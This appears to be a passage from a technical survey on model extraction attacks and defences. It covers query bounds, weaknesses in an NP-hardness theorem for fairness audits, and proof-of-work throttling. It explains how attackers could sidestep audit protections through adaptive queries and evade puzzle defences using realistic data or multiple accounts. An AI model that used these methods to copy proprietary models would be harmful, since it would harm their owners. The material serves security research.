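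Suppose an image classifier has 1.2 million parameters of 32 bits each, or 38.4 million bits in total, and every combination of values is equally likely. An answer made up of ten 32-bit scores carries at most 320 bits, so exact recovery takes at least 120,000 answers, which cost $12. The formula gives a bound of 120,000 × (1 − δ), but direct counting gives a stricter one, because with even one answer fewer than 120,000, the attacker's chance of success is at most 2⁻³²⁰. Fano's inequality is more useful when noise makes an answer carry less information than its length allows.

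This bound holds for every attacker, regardless of computing time, but it concerns exact recovery of incompressible parameters. Trained parameters are not uniformly random, and many combinations of parameters give the same function, as with rescaled ReLU units.

The gap between the size of the weights and the information an attacker needs is larger when the attacker needs only a good copy. The weights of a 64-feature linear classifier take up 2,048 bits at 32 bits each. By the area argument used for label-only classifiers, an attacker needs about 842 bits to find a random direction to within a geometric error of 10⁻⁴, and about 214 bits for an error of 0.1.

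For neural networks, the gap is much wider. Oliynyk and colleagues used only labels to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers that had about 5 million and 21 million parameters. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.32 bits, so exact recovery of 5 million incompressible 32-bit parameters would take at least 48 million labels. Their attacks used between 1,000 and 45,000 labels. Some of the copies started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, so they already had much of the necessary ability. The copies also reproduced the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, which matters only if the attacker wants to copy the mistakes too.

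A useful bound would have to count the models that a provider might plausibly have trained and that differ noticeably on real inputs. It would also have to subtract what the attacker can learn from public data and models. No one has a good estimate of that number for trained networks. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes more generally that current theory cannot quantify the fundamental limits of extraction under different constraints.

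### A hardness theorem for fairness audits

Computational hardness could provide a stronger certificate, but only if the attacker has to solve the hard problem. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a way to check a model for bias without exposing it to extraction. The auditor submits one person from each protected group and learns only how the model's decisions differ. With two groups, the answer is 1 if the model favours the first person, 0 if it treats both alike, and −1 if it favours the second.

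The theorem states that recovering the model from such answers is NP-hard. The proof considers a finite list of candidate models, a finite list of permitted queries, and a budget of B queries. It shows, by a reduction from the minimum test cover problem, that deciding whether some set of at most B queries can tell all the candidates apart is NP-complete.

An attacker doesn't have to solve this problem. In the hard cases the proof constructs, asking every query on the list identifies the model. With 1,000 candidates and 50 permitted queries, it may be hard to find out whether 12 would be enough, but the attacker can ask all 50 and compare the answers with each candidate. If the list is long, the attacker can repeatedly pick the query that separates the most pairs of candidates not yet told apart. A standard result on set cover guarantees that, with 1,000 candidates, this greedy method uses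 at most about 14 times the minimum number of queries.

The theorem also requires a fixed set of queries that works for every candidate, whereas an attacker can choose each query based on earlier answers. For example, a line of 1,000 inputs has 1,001 possible thresholds, and neighbouring thresholds differ on only one input. A fixed set must therefore contain all 1,000 inputs to tell them all apart, but binary search needs only ten queries.

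For some models, the audit queries hide almost nothing. Ajarra and Basu point out that a linear classifier through the origin gives opposite labels to x and −x. If the auditor may submit such a pair, the answer reveals the label of x, and every label-only attack works with the same number of queries.

Even their example with restricted pairs is easy to attack. It uses linear classifiers in the plane, and the second input is always the first one turned by 90 degrees. For any given classifier, the answer is 1 for exactly a quarter of the possible directions of the first input. Three queries spaced 90 degrees apart are enough to find the quarter-circle containing the direction of the target's weights, and each further query can halve the remaining range. Thirteen queries in total locate the direction to within 0.09 degrees.

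Ajarra and Basu separately measure leakage by the number of candidate models that the answers rule out. If 20 of 1,000 candidates remain, the audit has revealed log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6 bits. This measure treats all candidates as equally different. If the remaining 20 agree on almost every real input, the attacker can use any of them as a good copy.

### Proving theft and raising its price

*CREDIT* (2026) provides a certified method of checking whether a suspicious model is a copy, which could help the owner in a dispute. It does not certify resistance, because it does not bound the number of queries needed to make the copy. The owner also needs some access to the suspected copy, which a thief who uses the model privately will not provide.

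Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, instead require more computation per query from clients who seem to be learning too much. Before reading an answer, the client has to find a piece of text that, when added to a given string, produces a hash (a short digital fingerprint) starting with k zeros. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, while the server can check the solution with a single calculation.

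The provider sets k by estimating how much each client has learned. It trains a group of models on its own data, 50 of them for CIFAR-10, and takes their votes on each query. The less they agree, the higher the estimated leakage. The provider compares a client's total with the amount expected from an ordinary customer after the same number of queries, and makes the puzzles harder as the difference grows.

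| Method on CIFAR-10 | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch, real photographs | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Ordinary training, real photographs | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 65.7% |
| Knockoff, other photographs | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Knockoff, other photographs | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
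| DataFree, invented images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The defence's puzzles greatly slowed attackers who lacked realistic data. But MixMatch, an attack that also learns from unlabelled photographs, produced the best copy in less than three minutes. MixMatch also had the lowest estimated leakage of all the attacks on CIFAR-10, so the estimate is a poor guide to the quality of the copy, partly because it measures what the answers reveal about the provider's training data rather than about the model. A deeper problem is that a thief who sends realistic inputs looks like a customer. The provider cannot make the puzzles much harder for such a thief without also making them much harder for customers, which the usefulness constraint limits.

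The time a client must spend solving puzzles also depends on how many accounts it uses. In Dziedzic and colleagues' example rule, solving time grows exponentially with a client's excess leakage. If one account's excess meant that its next puzzle took 10,000 seconds, ten accounts sharing that excess equally would each spend about 2.5 seconds on their next puzzle. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the solving time for each query separately, so that splitting queries between accounts saves no time, but they leave building and testing this to future work.
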